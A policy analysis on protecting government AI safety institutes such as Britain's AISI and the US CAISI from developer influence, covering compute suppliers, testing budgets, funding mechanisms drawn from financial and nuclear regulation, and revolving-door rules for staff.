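Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, examined cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in a January 2025 report. They found that the cloud companies had rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. A bad test result could therefore cost a cloud company money by reducing both the value of its stake in the developer and the developer's spending on computing.

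That gives a cloud company a motive to interfere, but the company also has a strong reason not to. Governments and banks store sensitive data on these clouds, and a company caught reading a government's tests would risk losing them as customers. The company could interfere less visibly by being slow to provide extra chips during a busy week. An institute can protect itself by encrypting its data, keeping its own logs and holding a contract with a second supplier.

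Neither institute appears to publish a full list of its computing suppliers. Universities run AISI's best-known machines, with Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. Dawn uses Intel chips, while Isambard-AI uses chips from NVIDIA, which agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. That investment should matter less than a cloud company's stake, because a chipmaker doesn't normally see what its customers run or have the means to stop it. Much less is known about CAISI's suppliers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has its own powerful computers, but Transformer notes that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

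### Public programmes in Britain and the United States

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed Britain's institute, AISI, a dedicated share of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which consists mainly of the supercomputers Isambard-AI and Dawn. The roadmap let AISI decide how to use its share, so testers don't have to justify each test to an outside committee. But it did not specify how large the share would be, and because it is a policy paper, ministers could take the share away without asking Parliament.

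The AIRR had a capacity of 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025, or 21 quintillion calculations a second. The government plans to raise this to 420 by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. In April 2026, both machines still had the same number of chips as at the AIRR's launch the previous July, including about 1,024 in Dawn, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. Annual spending is expected to pass £300 million only in 2029, so much of the new capacity will probably arrive late in that period.

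Some of this compute will also come from companies. The roadmap combines public supercomputers with commercial cloud services and considers letting private partners build and operate new machines. The government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) page added a call for cloud access in July 2026. If Microsoft or Amazon ran part of the AIRR, AISI's "public" compute could belong to a company that invests in an AI developer. The roadmap promises a range of suppliers and continued "strategic control", but these will protect AISI only if the contracts stop operators from inspecting its work or suspending it without notice.

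Other British evaluators can apply to use the AIRR. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* lists public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized companies as eligible if they do the project in Britain and aim to benefit the country. A small British testing company could therefore check some of AISI's work on open models on a machine that no developer controls.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) relies more on companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and by September 2026 it had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award for a centre to run it. The centre will coordinate machines that companies, universities and federal agencies provide. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and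 GovExec (2026) names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

*Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), UCR Research Computing's guide for university researchers, lists credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models among the resources NAIRR offers. An evaluator who uses these credits is still testing on servers that the developer or its partners control. Unlike the AIRR, which reserves capacity for AISI, NAIRR does not appear to reserve any for CAISI.

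The only available figure for NAIRR's total capacity is about 3.77 exaFLOPS. It comes from a post on Granted AI's company blog, *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, which attributes it to the foundation. The post doesn't give the numerical precision of the calculations, so the figure can't be compared with Britain's. NAIRR's legal position is also weak. The foundation now treats it as permanent, but MeriTalk reported that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally.

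### CalCompute and the proposed surcharge

California's CalCompute has no capacity yet. A 2025 state AI safety law calls for a consortium to plan it, and the text on Counsel Stack specifies a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform". Neither national programme meets that standard. However, the section takes effect only if the legislature funds it, which it has not done. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026, and an independent group then formed a consortium with the responsible agency's approval. The consortium is due to report by 1 January 2027.

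On 16 November 2026 the same agency published a report proposing that independent researchers use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems and their safety measures. Developers would pay for this through a surcharge on their fees to independent auditors. If developers paid auditors $100 million a year, for example, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $10 million.

The surcharge would require developers to pay for independent testing. But unlike an ordinary levy, it would raise less money if developers bought fewer or cheaper audits. California could prevent this by specifying how much testing each model needs. The report also suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, which would give developers less control over how much they pay.

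The law also lets the University of California, if it hosts CalCompute, accept private donations for the project, and the section doesn't exclude developers as donors. A large donation could make the university reluctant to host research that embarrassed the donor. The law requires the consortium's report to describe any proposed partnerships with technology companies, but a donation might come after the report.

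Even a well-funded CalCompute would leave evaluators dependent on developers for access to closed models. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them. Free computing would reduce METR's costs but probably do little about that pressure.

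### How much testing can an institute afford?

An institute that pays for its own computing can decide how hard to push a model. Epoch's test on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how much that decision can affect the result. Each model got one attempt at each problem and could spend up to $300 on it, so a full run cost at most

68 × $300 = $20,400.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and reached its spending limit on each of the other 66, for a total cost of about $20,265. Four other models solved none of the problems.

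Epoch then reran Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems, and the total cost passed $220,000, about 11 times the cost of the first run. The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617, so the original $300 limit alone would have ruled them out. Luck also played a part, because Astra solved each of these problems in only some of its attempts.

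The same thing could happen in a test for dangerous abilities. If an institute stops after spending $300 and an attacker is willing to spend $1,000, the institute may wrongly report that a model cannot do something. A developer can spend far more than either. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release. This suggests how much an outside tester with a fixed budget can miss, although better models and human mathematicians may also have contributed to the solutions.

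CAISI has about $15 million this year, counting half of a two-year loan, and AISI has almost six times as much. If an institute tested ten models a year and ran ten studies as expensive as Epoch's on each, it would spend $22 million, which is more than CAISI's budget and about a quarter of AISI's. An institute would therefore be tempted to accept free use of a model, even though the developer could then decide when the tests had become too expensive.

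Epoch calculated its spending from developers' standard prices, which include a profit and are a poor guide to what a public machine would cost to run. Public compute might make such tests cheaper, but a closed model can run on it only if the developer hands over the weights.

### Checking the industry's calculations

American nuclear regulators have been able to make their own safety calculations since the 1970s. Before then, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its reactor development division controlled much of the safety research. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model of a reactor core, which cast doubt on computer predictions that the system would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split up the commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own research office.

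A company that wants to build or modify a reactor calculates how the reactor would behave in an accident and submits the results. NRC staff can repeat important calculations using the agency's own computer programs. TRACE predicts how water and steam would move through a damaged reactor, and MELCOR simulates what happens if the fuel melts. The NRC's research office compares the programs' predictions with experiments. If the company's answer differs from the NRC's, staff can ask why before they approve the design.

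An AI institute cannot copy this arrangement by buying computers. The NRC can model a reactor from its design because the physics is public knowledge and the company must provide the data. Nobody can predict from a similar description what a closed AI model will do, so testers have to run the model itself. The closest equivalent to the NRC's programs is probably Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running tests, which Epoch used for its Erdős problems. Inspect lets outsiders repeat a test on any model they can access.

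The NRC isn't completely independent of industry either. To save money it shares some experiments with the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, but the two bodies analyse the data separately. An AI safety institute and a developer could likewise share the results of an expensive test and interpret them separately.

European bank regulators relied more heavily on the industry's own calculations. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Supervisors had to approve each model, but the banks built the models and supplied the estimates.

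*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared these estimates with what happened to the loans. Banks had systematically understated the risk, and more so when they had more to gain. A 2016 version of the study put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than loans under the older, simpler rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the risk they weren't reporting.

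The German supervisors could inspect the banks' models but still approved some that produced biased estimates. The researchers found the bias by examining records of defaults and interest rates, which did not require a supercomputer. An institute could run a similar check on developers by comparing their claims before a model's release with the incidents that follow, or with how they treat the model themselves. For example, a company might tell the institute that a model posed little risk of cyberattacks while forbidding its own staff to use it on internal networks. The institute would need incident reports and internal documents to make these comparisons. The results would be less certain than in banking, because a bank knows when a borrower stops paying, while a developer may never learn that someone used its model in an attack.

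## How should an institute be funded?

An institute can pay for its own computing or compete with developers for staff only if its funding continues after it publishes something unwelcome. Whether funding continues depends on who can cut it and how quickly.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation (money that a legislature votes each year) | The legislature, or the committee that writes the spending bill | Within a year, or at once if no bill passes in time |
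| Multi-year budget without a ring fence | Ministers | At any point in the period |
| Multi-year budget ring-fenced by law | The legislature, by passing a new law | Usually months or years |
| Levy that the legislature must release each year | The same people as for a yearly appropriation | Within a year |
| Levy that the institute collects and keeps | The legislature, by passing a new law, or a head of the institute who declines to collect it | Months or years for a new law, but weeks for an unwilling head |
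| Gifts in kind from developers | The developer | At once, unless a contract prevents it |

### What AISI and CAISI can count on

AISI has a multi-year budget, but it is not ring-fenced. The Treasury gave it £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set British departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that this was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to build up the British AI industry and get more people to use AI. DSIT, AISI's department at the time, planned to pay £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025).

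DSIT meant the £60 million to maintain AISI's existing operations, but it made no allowance for inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the last payment will buy what £56.5 million buys in the first year. DSIT also called its figures "a guide" and kept the freedom to move money away from programmes that underspent or performed poorly. A minister who disliked AISI's reports could probably have moved its money elsewhere without asking Parliament.

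The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million to AISI's funding. HM Treasury also announced money for research on AI and jobs, for which it gave a yearly figure, but for AISI it gave only the total, without stating the period or promising to ring-fence the money. If AISI receives the money evenly over the last three years of its settlement, it will have £100 million a year. If it must spend everything in one year, it will have £180 million and then drop back to £60 million. That would let it buy computing but not hire many permanent staff. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) noted that the same Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Ministers who found AISI troublesome could send new money to a body like this without cutting AISI's budget.

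Before the Budget, the trade association techUK asked for an increase in AISI's funding, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million "a welcome win". An institute that owes part of its growth to companies' lobbying may worry about what those companies will ask for after a damaging report, although neither techUK's request nor OpenAI's lobbying for CAISI shows that companies expect lenient testing.

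CAISI's position is much weaker. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for it in fiscal 2026, which is a ceiling, not a guaranteed sum. According to Transformer, the rest of its roughly $15 million came from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. When the loan runs out, CAISI will be back to $10 million unless Congress provides more. If it had to repay the whole loan, that would take a full year's appropriation.

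In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer also pointed to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

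Even the $20 million would not be certain, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend money. Congress decides separately each year how much to provide, and it is often late. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the bill that funds the Commerce Department. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported a senior Democratic senator's warning that Congress had not settled its spending totals and a government shutdown was approaching. Congress usually avoids a shutdown by passing a stopgap law that holds agencies at the previous year's rate and forbids new projects. When it fails to pass one, most civil servants have to stop work. The shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, long enough for an institute to miss a model's entire pre-release test even if nobody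 meant to weaken the institute.

### A levy that Congress had to release

A levy makes the industry pay for the institute, which then doesn't have to compete with hospitals or the army for money, but it can still leave the institute vulnerable if legislators control its spending. Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies that bought mortgages from lenders. OFHEO charged the companies for the cost of supervising them, but it could spend only what Congress approved each year. This gave the companies a reason to lobby the committees that approved the money, even though cutting OFHEO's budget saved taxpayers nothing.

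OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts in 2003. In its final report, published in May 2006, OFHEO said that Fannie Mae's senior managers had told the company's lobbyists to get Congress to request an investigation of the examiners, and to get wording into a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's funding until it had a new director. OFHEO finished the examination anyway, and Fannie Mae had to correct its past profits by $6.3 billion and pay a $400 million penalty.

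Congress replaced OFHEO in July 2008 with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which collects its own assessments and spends them without yearly approval from Congress. Fannie Mae's lobbyists could therefore no longer use the yearly budget to put pressure on the regulator. But the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that September, so the new arrangement has never been tested against them as independent businesses. Secure funding for OFHEO would probably not have saved the companies, because the law had let them hold very little capital against their losses.

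America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, is in much the same position as OFHEO was. By law it must recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, through a yearly fee of more than $5 million for each working reactor and an hourly charge for reviewing applications. The fees go to the Treasury, and Congress still decides what the NRC may spend. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House* reported that the NRC's 2027 funding depended on an annual spending bill that had not yet passed.

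In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, whose subcommittee wrote the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), threatened to cut it by about a third unless the commission changed how it regulated. The NRC then overhauled its inspections and introduced the colour-coded grades it still publishes. Many people in the industry and the NRC had thought the old ratings were too subjective, so the threat may have improved the regulator. A similar threat could just as easily have weakened it, and the fees the NRC collected from the companies it regulated did not protect it from such threats.

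The hourly charge also gives applicants a reason to complain whenever staff look harder, because a careful review costs them more than a quick one. In 2024 Congress lowered the hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors. An AI safety institute that charged developers by the hour would face similar complaints over every extra week of testing. A flat yearly levy would avoid them.

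### Paymasters who could walk away

The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the American audit profession's self-regulation from 1977, relied on the accountants' professional body for its money. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, asked the board to check whether large audit firms were obeying the rules against owning shares in their clients. An investigation had just found thousands of breaches at PricewaterhouseCoopers. That May, the professional body told the board in writing that it would not pay for the reviews, a decision that required no legislative vote or official order.

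The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, soon after the collapse of the energy company Enron discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Later that year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Publicly traded companies pay for most of its work through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value, so an auditor that dislikes an inspection can no longer cut off its funding. However, the SEC approves the new board's budget each year, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the new board and give its work to the SEC, though the provision did not pass the Senate.

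Gifts in kind from developers would put an institute in the old board's position. The model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could be worth twice what the government is spending on the lab. If AISI came to rely on credits on that scale, a developer could end an investigation by not renewing them. The credits would also cost the developer less than their stated value, because it would pay only for running the model. An institute has to accept access to the models it tests, but it can pay for everything else, including the models its staff use to write software and analyse results.

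The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) charged compulsory fees to the thrifts it supervised, which were American savings institutions that mainly made home loans. But a thrift could choose to convert into a bank and pay its fees to a different regulator. Banks could also become thrifts, as the large mortgage lender Countrywide did in March 2007. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, provided 12 to 15 per cent of the OTS's fee income from 2003 to 2008.

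If a firm pays 15 per cent of a regulator's income, and strict treatment raises the chance that the firm leaves by 20 percentage points, strictness costs the regulator an expected 3 per cent of its income (0.15 × 0.2). Even if the regulator's staff never make this calculation, they know that the firm pays for many of their jobs.

Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly found weaknesses in Washington Mutual's lending. Their superiors accepted the company's promises to improve and kept rating it fundamentally sound until 2008, the year it became the largest bank failure in American history. IndyMac, another thrift the OTS supervised, had failed two months earlier. Fees can't fully explain the OTS's poor supervision, because regulators that relied less on a single firm also misjudged the housing market. Congress still abolished the OTS in 2010 and restricted banks from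 changing regulators while under a serious enforcement order.

Governments could recreate the OTS's problem in AI by letting developers choose who tests them. An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested accepting tests by institutes in other countries. If the fee went to the institute that did the testing, a small institute might try to attract developers with quick, undemanding tests. Charging developers a levy wherever they sell their models, regardless of who tests them, would remove that incentive.

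### When the head of the agency refuses the money

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had some of the best-protected funding of any American regulator. Congress created it in 2010 to protect borrowers and other customers of financial firms. To shield it from the lobbying that OFHEO had faced, Congress let the bureau take its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Each quarter, the director requests what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a yearly limit. That limit was originally 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

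Lenders' associations argued that this arrangement took away Congress's constitutional power over public money. The Supreme Court rejected their argument seven to two in May 2024. In February 2025, the Trump administration's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Congress lowered the limit from 12 to 6.5 per cent in July 2025.

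In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only out of profits, and that the Fed had none because it was paying out more in interest than it earned. A federal judge rejected that argument in late December. Vought requested $145 million in January 2026, while the wider legal dispute over his attempts to shrink the bureau continued.

The bureau's funding had survived years of industry opposition, but it still depended on the bureau's own head, Vought, who refused to request money. His refusal was political control, whatever lenders thought of it. An AI safety institute could avoid this weakness if the law required the Treasury to pay it on fixed dates, without a request from the director. A legislature could still reduce the payments by passing a new law, as Congress did in July 2025, but it would have to do so openly.

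A serious objection to permanent funding is that money elected representatives can't withhold also protects a wasteful or biased institute. The objection is weaker against a fixed term of about five years, because legislators could review the institute's work before setting the next budget. They also don't have to leave that budget to ministers. In Britain, a commission of MPs, instead of the Treasury, examines the budget of the National Audit Office, which audits government departments. A similar commission could set AISI's budget and explain any cut to Parliament.

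### Working out an AI levy

The largest developers could easily afford to fund an institute, but deciding how to divide the cost is harder. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay AISI's entire £60 million annual cost with well under 1 per cent of its turnover.

The European Commission charges very large online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. No platform pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide yearly profit. This limit would work badly for AI, because a developer that was losing money, as OpenAI was in 2025, would pay nothing and leave its rivals to cover its share. Basing the charge on turnover or on the computing used in training would avoid this, though the second option might give developers a reason to under-report their computing.

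The method for calculating a levy also has to be legally secure. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the decisions in force for up to a year to give the Commission time to correct the mistake. A new institute might not survive having to repay a year's levy after a similar judgment, so it should have a reserve.

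A levy with a fixed rate leaves an institute dependent on its largest payer. If one developer provides 40 per cent of a £100 million budget and leaves the country, the institute loses £40 million. The law could instead fix the total and divide it among the developers that remain. The institute would then lose nothing, but four remaining developers with equal shares would each pay £25 million instead of £15 million. American nuclear companies faced a similar increase as reactors closed, and in 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee for each working reactor. A government could agree to use taxes to cover any shortfall that such a cap caused.

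A flat fee of £5 million would be trivial for Google but ruinous for a new company. Under Stigler's theory, established developers might quietly welcome such a fee. Exempting companies below a certain turnover would protect small developers and cost the institute little.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The funding problem is often worse for private evaluators, because the developer chooses whom to hire and how much to pay. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several plans to license private organisations to check developers. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. Under most of these plans, the developer would choose and pay the verifier, and a verifier that depended on repeat business might be lenient.

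The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to submit yearly reports by outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups, and one group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Independent engineers visited some of the plants without warning and repeated the auditors' measurements.

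Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They presumably expected the regulator to act once it had honest readings. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors.

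In November 2026 a panel of four experts appointed by California's governor suggested something similar for AI. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the panel wanted the state to license auditors, and to consider having officials assign evaluations to them instead of letting developers choose. Random Lengths News lists Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, among the members. She had earlier developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers pay licensed private regulators. If the state assigned evaluations, private evaluators would still do them, but developers could not reward a lenient one with more work.

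The Gujarat researchers, however, changed several things together, so they couldn't show how well random assignment would have worked without central payment or repeat measurements. The Californian panel's proposed surcharge for CalCompute implies that developers would go on paying auditors, and could therefore still argue over bills and the hours spent on a test. A state that wanted the full reform would collect the money itself, pay evaluators a set fee and have someone repeat a sample of their work. If it rechecked one report in five at random, an evaluator who falsified ten reports would have about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

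AI tests are harder to recheck than chimney emissions. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, but two honest teams may get different results from the same model if one spends more, as Epoch's runs on the Erdős problems showed. The second team would need the same budget and the same version of the model, which the developer would have to keep available. Before accusing anyone, the state should also look for a pattern across many reports, such as an evaluator's errors nearly always making models look safer. Bonuses for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would avoid the danger of paying testers for every risk they find, because exaggerating a risk would also cost them money.

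California would also have far fewer evaluators to choose from than Gujarat had auditors. If only three organisations could test whether a model could help with biological weapons, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon and might still try to stay on good terms with it. Officials could steer a favoured company towards a lenient evaluator, but a public lottery among the qualified organisations would make this harder than case-by-case decisions.

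AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money. For accidents an insurer can afford to pay for, that is a stronger incentive than a verifier's reputation. It is weaker for a catastrophe, since an insurer can't lose more than it owns. A developer could also still shop around for the insurer that scrutinized it least.

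## Do limits on moving between institutes and developers help?

A secure budget lets an institute hire good testers, but many of the best candidates work for the companies it tests, and some of its staff will later leave for those companies. Governments can restrict movement in both directions, but if the restrictions are too tight, the institute will lose the people who understand the models best.

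### Why people move in both directions

Few people have trained or attacked a leading AI model, and most of them learned how at a developer. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, previously led governance work at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

These specialists have many offers and expect to start a new job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the commission helped AISI compete for them. The commission normally requires open competition for government jobs, but it let AISI appoint some specialists without a competition if they passed technical and behavioural interviews. AISI must report on these appointments, and the commission publishes the more senior ones. The arrangement is meant for fixed-term work, so some of these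 recruits will need another job within a few years.

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team* offers testers between £65,000 and £145,000. Almost half of the top salary is a technical allowance added to a base of £74,605. The best-paid testers can therefore earn more than the £100,000 minimum for the institute's director, according to *Director AISI*, its 2026 job advertisement. Developers can still pay senior researchers several times as much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical talent anyway, but keeping it may be harder. Even the director is asked, but not required, to stay for three years.

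### The rules at the three institutes

A government can make officials declare their interests, sell shares in developers, or stay out of decisions about a former or future employer (recusal). It can also make them wait before joining a developer (a cooling-off period). The main rules for AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office come from general civil service law rather than rules written for AI testers.

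| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring interests | Staff declare relevant interests to their department, which published the chair's | Senior staff file public reports, and some others file confidential ones | Staff declare possible conflicts before starting and while in post |
| Shares in developers | Case by case | Staff must sell them or avoid matters that affect them, apart from some small holdings | Staff may not keep stakes that could impair their independence |
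| Former employers | Case by case | Staff normally avoid matters involving a former employer for a year | Staff must avoid matters in which they have a personal interest |
| Jobs with developers | The department can impose a waiting period or other conditions | No general ban, but limits on representing the new employer to the government | The Commission can forbid a job related to recent work for up to two years |

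Britain's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) normally apply for one year after an official leaves, or two for the senior civil service. Officials must ask permission to join any organisation they had official dealings with in their last two years. That should cover almost any tester who wants to join a developer whose model they tested. But the rules don't provide for fines, and departments have to publish only their decisions about senior officials. Most testers appear from their base pay to rank below that level, so the public would not learn what conditions they were given. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) promised audits of these lower-grade cases from 2026.

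The conditions placed on a departing official can be light even when the case is published. DSIT (2026) recorded that its head of AI incubation left on 31 March 2026 and joined the Tony Blair Institute on 13 April. The department told him to avoid commercial discussions that might involve his new employer until he left, and not to use privileged information afterwards.

American law lets a CAISI tester take a job at a developer immediately after leaving. It forbids officials to work on matters affecting a company while they are negotiating for a job there. After they leave, they can never represent the company to the government on a specific matter, such as a testing agreement, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule, a one-year ban on paid work for a bank they recently supervised.

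Ian Hogarth, an investor who became the first chair of Britain's institute in 2023, owned shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his Anthropic stake at a price calculated as of the month he took office, so he gained nothing from any later rise in its value, including any caused by the institute's work. Setting the price this way also suits testers who arrive with shares in a private company, because such shares can take months to sell.

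Recusal hurts an institute more. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board while he was a senior technical adviser at CAISI. He agreed to recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Including other developers' models makes sense, because a harsh report on Anthropic could help OpenAI, but it also removed one of CAISI's most experienced evaluators from its main work. CAISI had already lost much of his time in August, when he returned to run the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he wrote that he would continue to advise both governments and developers.

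Recusal may not satisfy the public when someone holds two posts at once. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, and ARIA's parent department agreed on safeguards. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reported that the arrangement lasted five days.

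Rules for an institute's staff don't cover the politicians above it. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, took a paid advisory post at Anthropic in 2025. The *Advice Letter* (2025) from ACOBA, the official committee on such jobs, considered the appointment under separate rules for former ministers. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) quoted ACOBA's former chair calling the committee "dead in the water, next to useless". The government abolished it in October 2025.

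### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The usual worry is that officials treat a company gently in the hope of a job, which economists call the quid pro quo hypothesis. Under the opposite hypothesis, regulatory schooling, officials make themselves more valuable by mastering complicated rules and enforcing them strictly. Zheng's *The revolving door* reviewed a growing body of studies that found either no clear sign of capture or stricter regulation by officials who later changed sides.

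In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators to track moves between government and the private sector from 1988 to 2013. To measure how strict regulators were, they counted severe public orders against banks, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, by agency, state and year. If officials were being lenient to get jobs later, fewer should have left for the private sector when enforcement was strict.

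Slightly more people left the regulators when enforcement was stronger, and many more joined. The link between enforcement and arrivals was about six times as strong as the link with departures. Both results fit the schooling hypothesis, which holds that people join to learn the rules and leave when that knowledge is most valuable. But totals for a whole agency can hide an examiner who did one bank a favour, and Lucca and colleagues called their test "admittedly naïve".

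Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry. Investors might have expected favours, but the firms also became safer. In the next quarter, firm-specific swings in their share prices fell by about 7.5 per cent of their average. Shive and Forster found no such fall when firms hired from an agency that did not regulate them.

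The two researchers also found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public enforcement, so they concluded that any favours were "not flagrant". The study does not prove that former regulators made the firms safer, because a firm that already planned to take fewer risks might have hired one to help.

Other research gives more reason for concern. A 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which Lucca and colleagues cite, found that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted in its favour more often in their last year in office. Brezis and Cariolle found that, of the 20 largest diversified American banks, the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most valuable knowledge and contacts. Staff moves could therefore favour the biggest companies even if regulators were no more lenient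 overall. Rich AI developers could easily have the same advantage over small ones.

The schooling hypothesis fits AI testing well in one respect. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours has shown the skill that a developer wants to hire. But the tester can impress the developer by reporting the flaw privately, and publishing it or arguing against the model's release may do much less for the tester's career. Job prospects could make testers better at finding flaws but less willing to publish them or oppose a release. The banking studies cannot settle this, because they measured enforcement, and institutes have no enforcement powers.

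### Deference at the New York Federal Reserve

An official can defer to a company without wanting a job there. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the bank's supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and reported that examiners feared contradicting their superiors, that the search for consensus watered down their findings, and that supervisors deferred too much to banks. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

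The New York Fed then recruited more outside specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. Some concerned a deal in which Goldman took a fee to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. A senior supervisor called the deal "legal but shady". After his team questioned Goldman about it, one colleague worried that too much criticism would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals. An institute that relies on voluntary access has more reason to worry that criticism will make developers less open.

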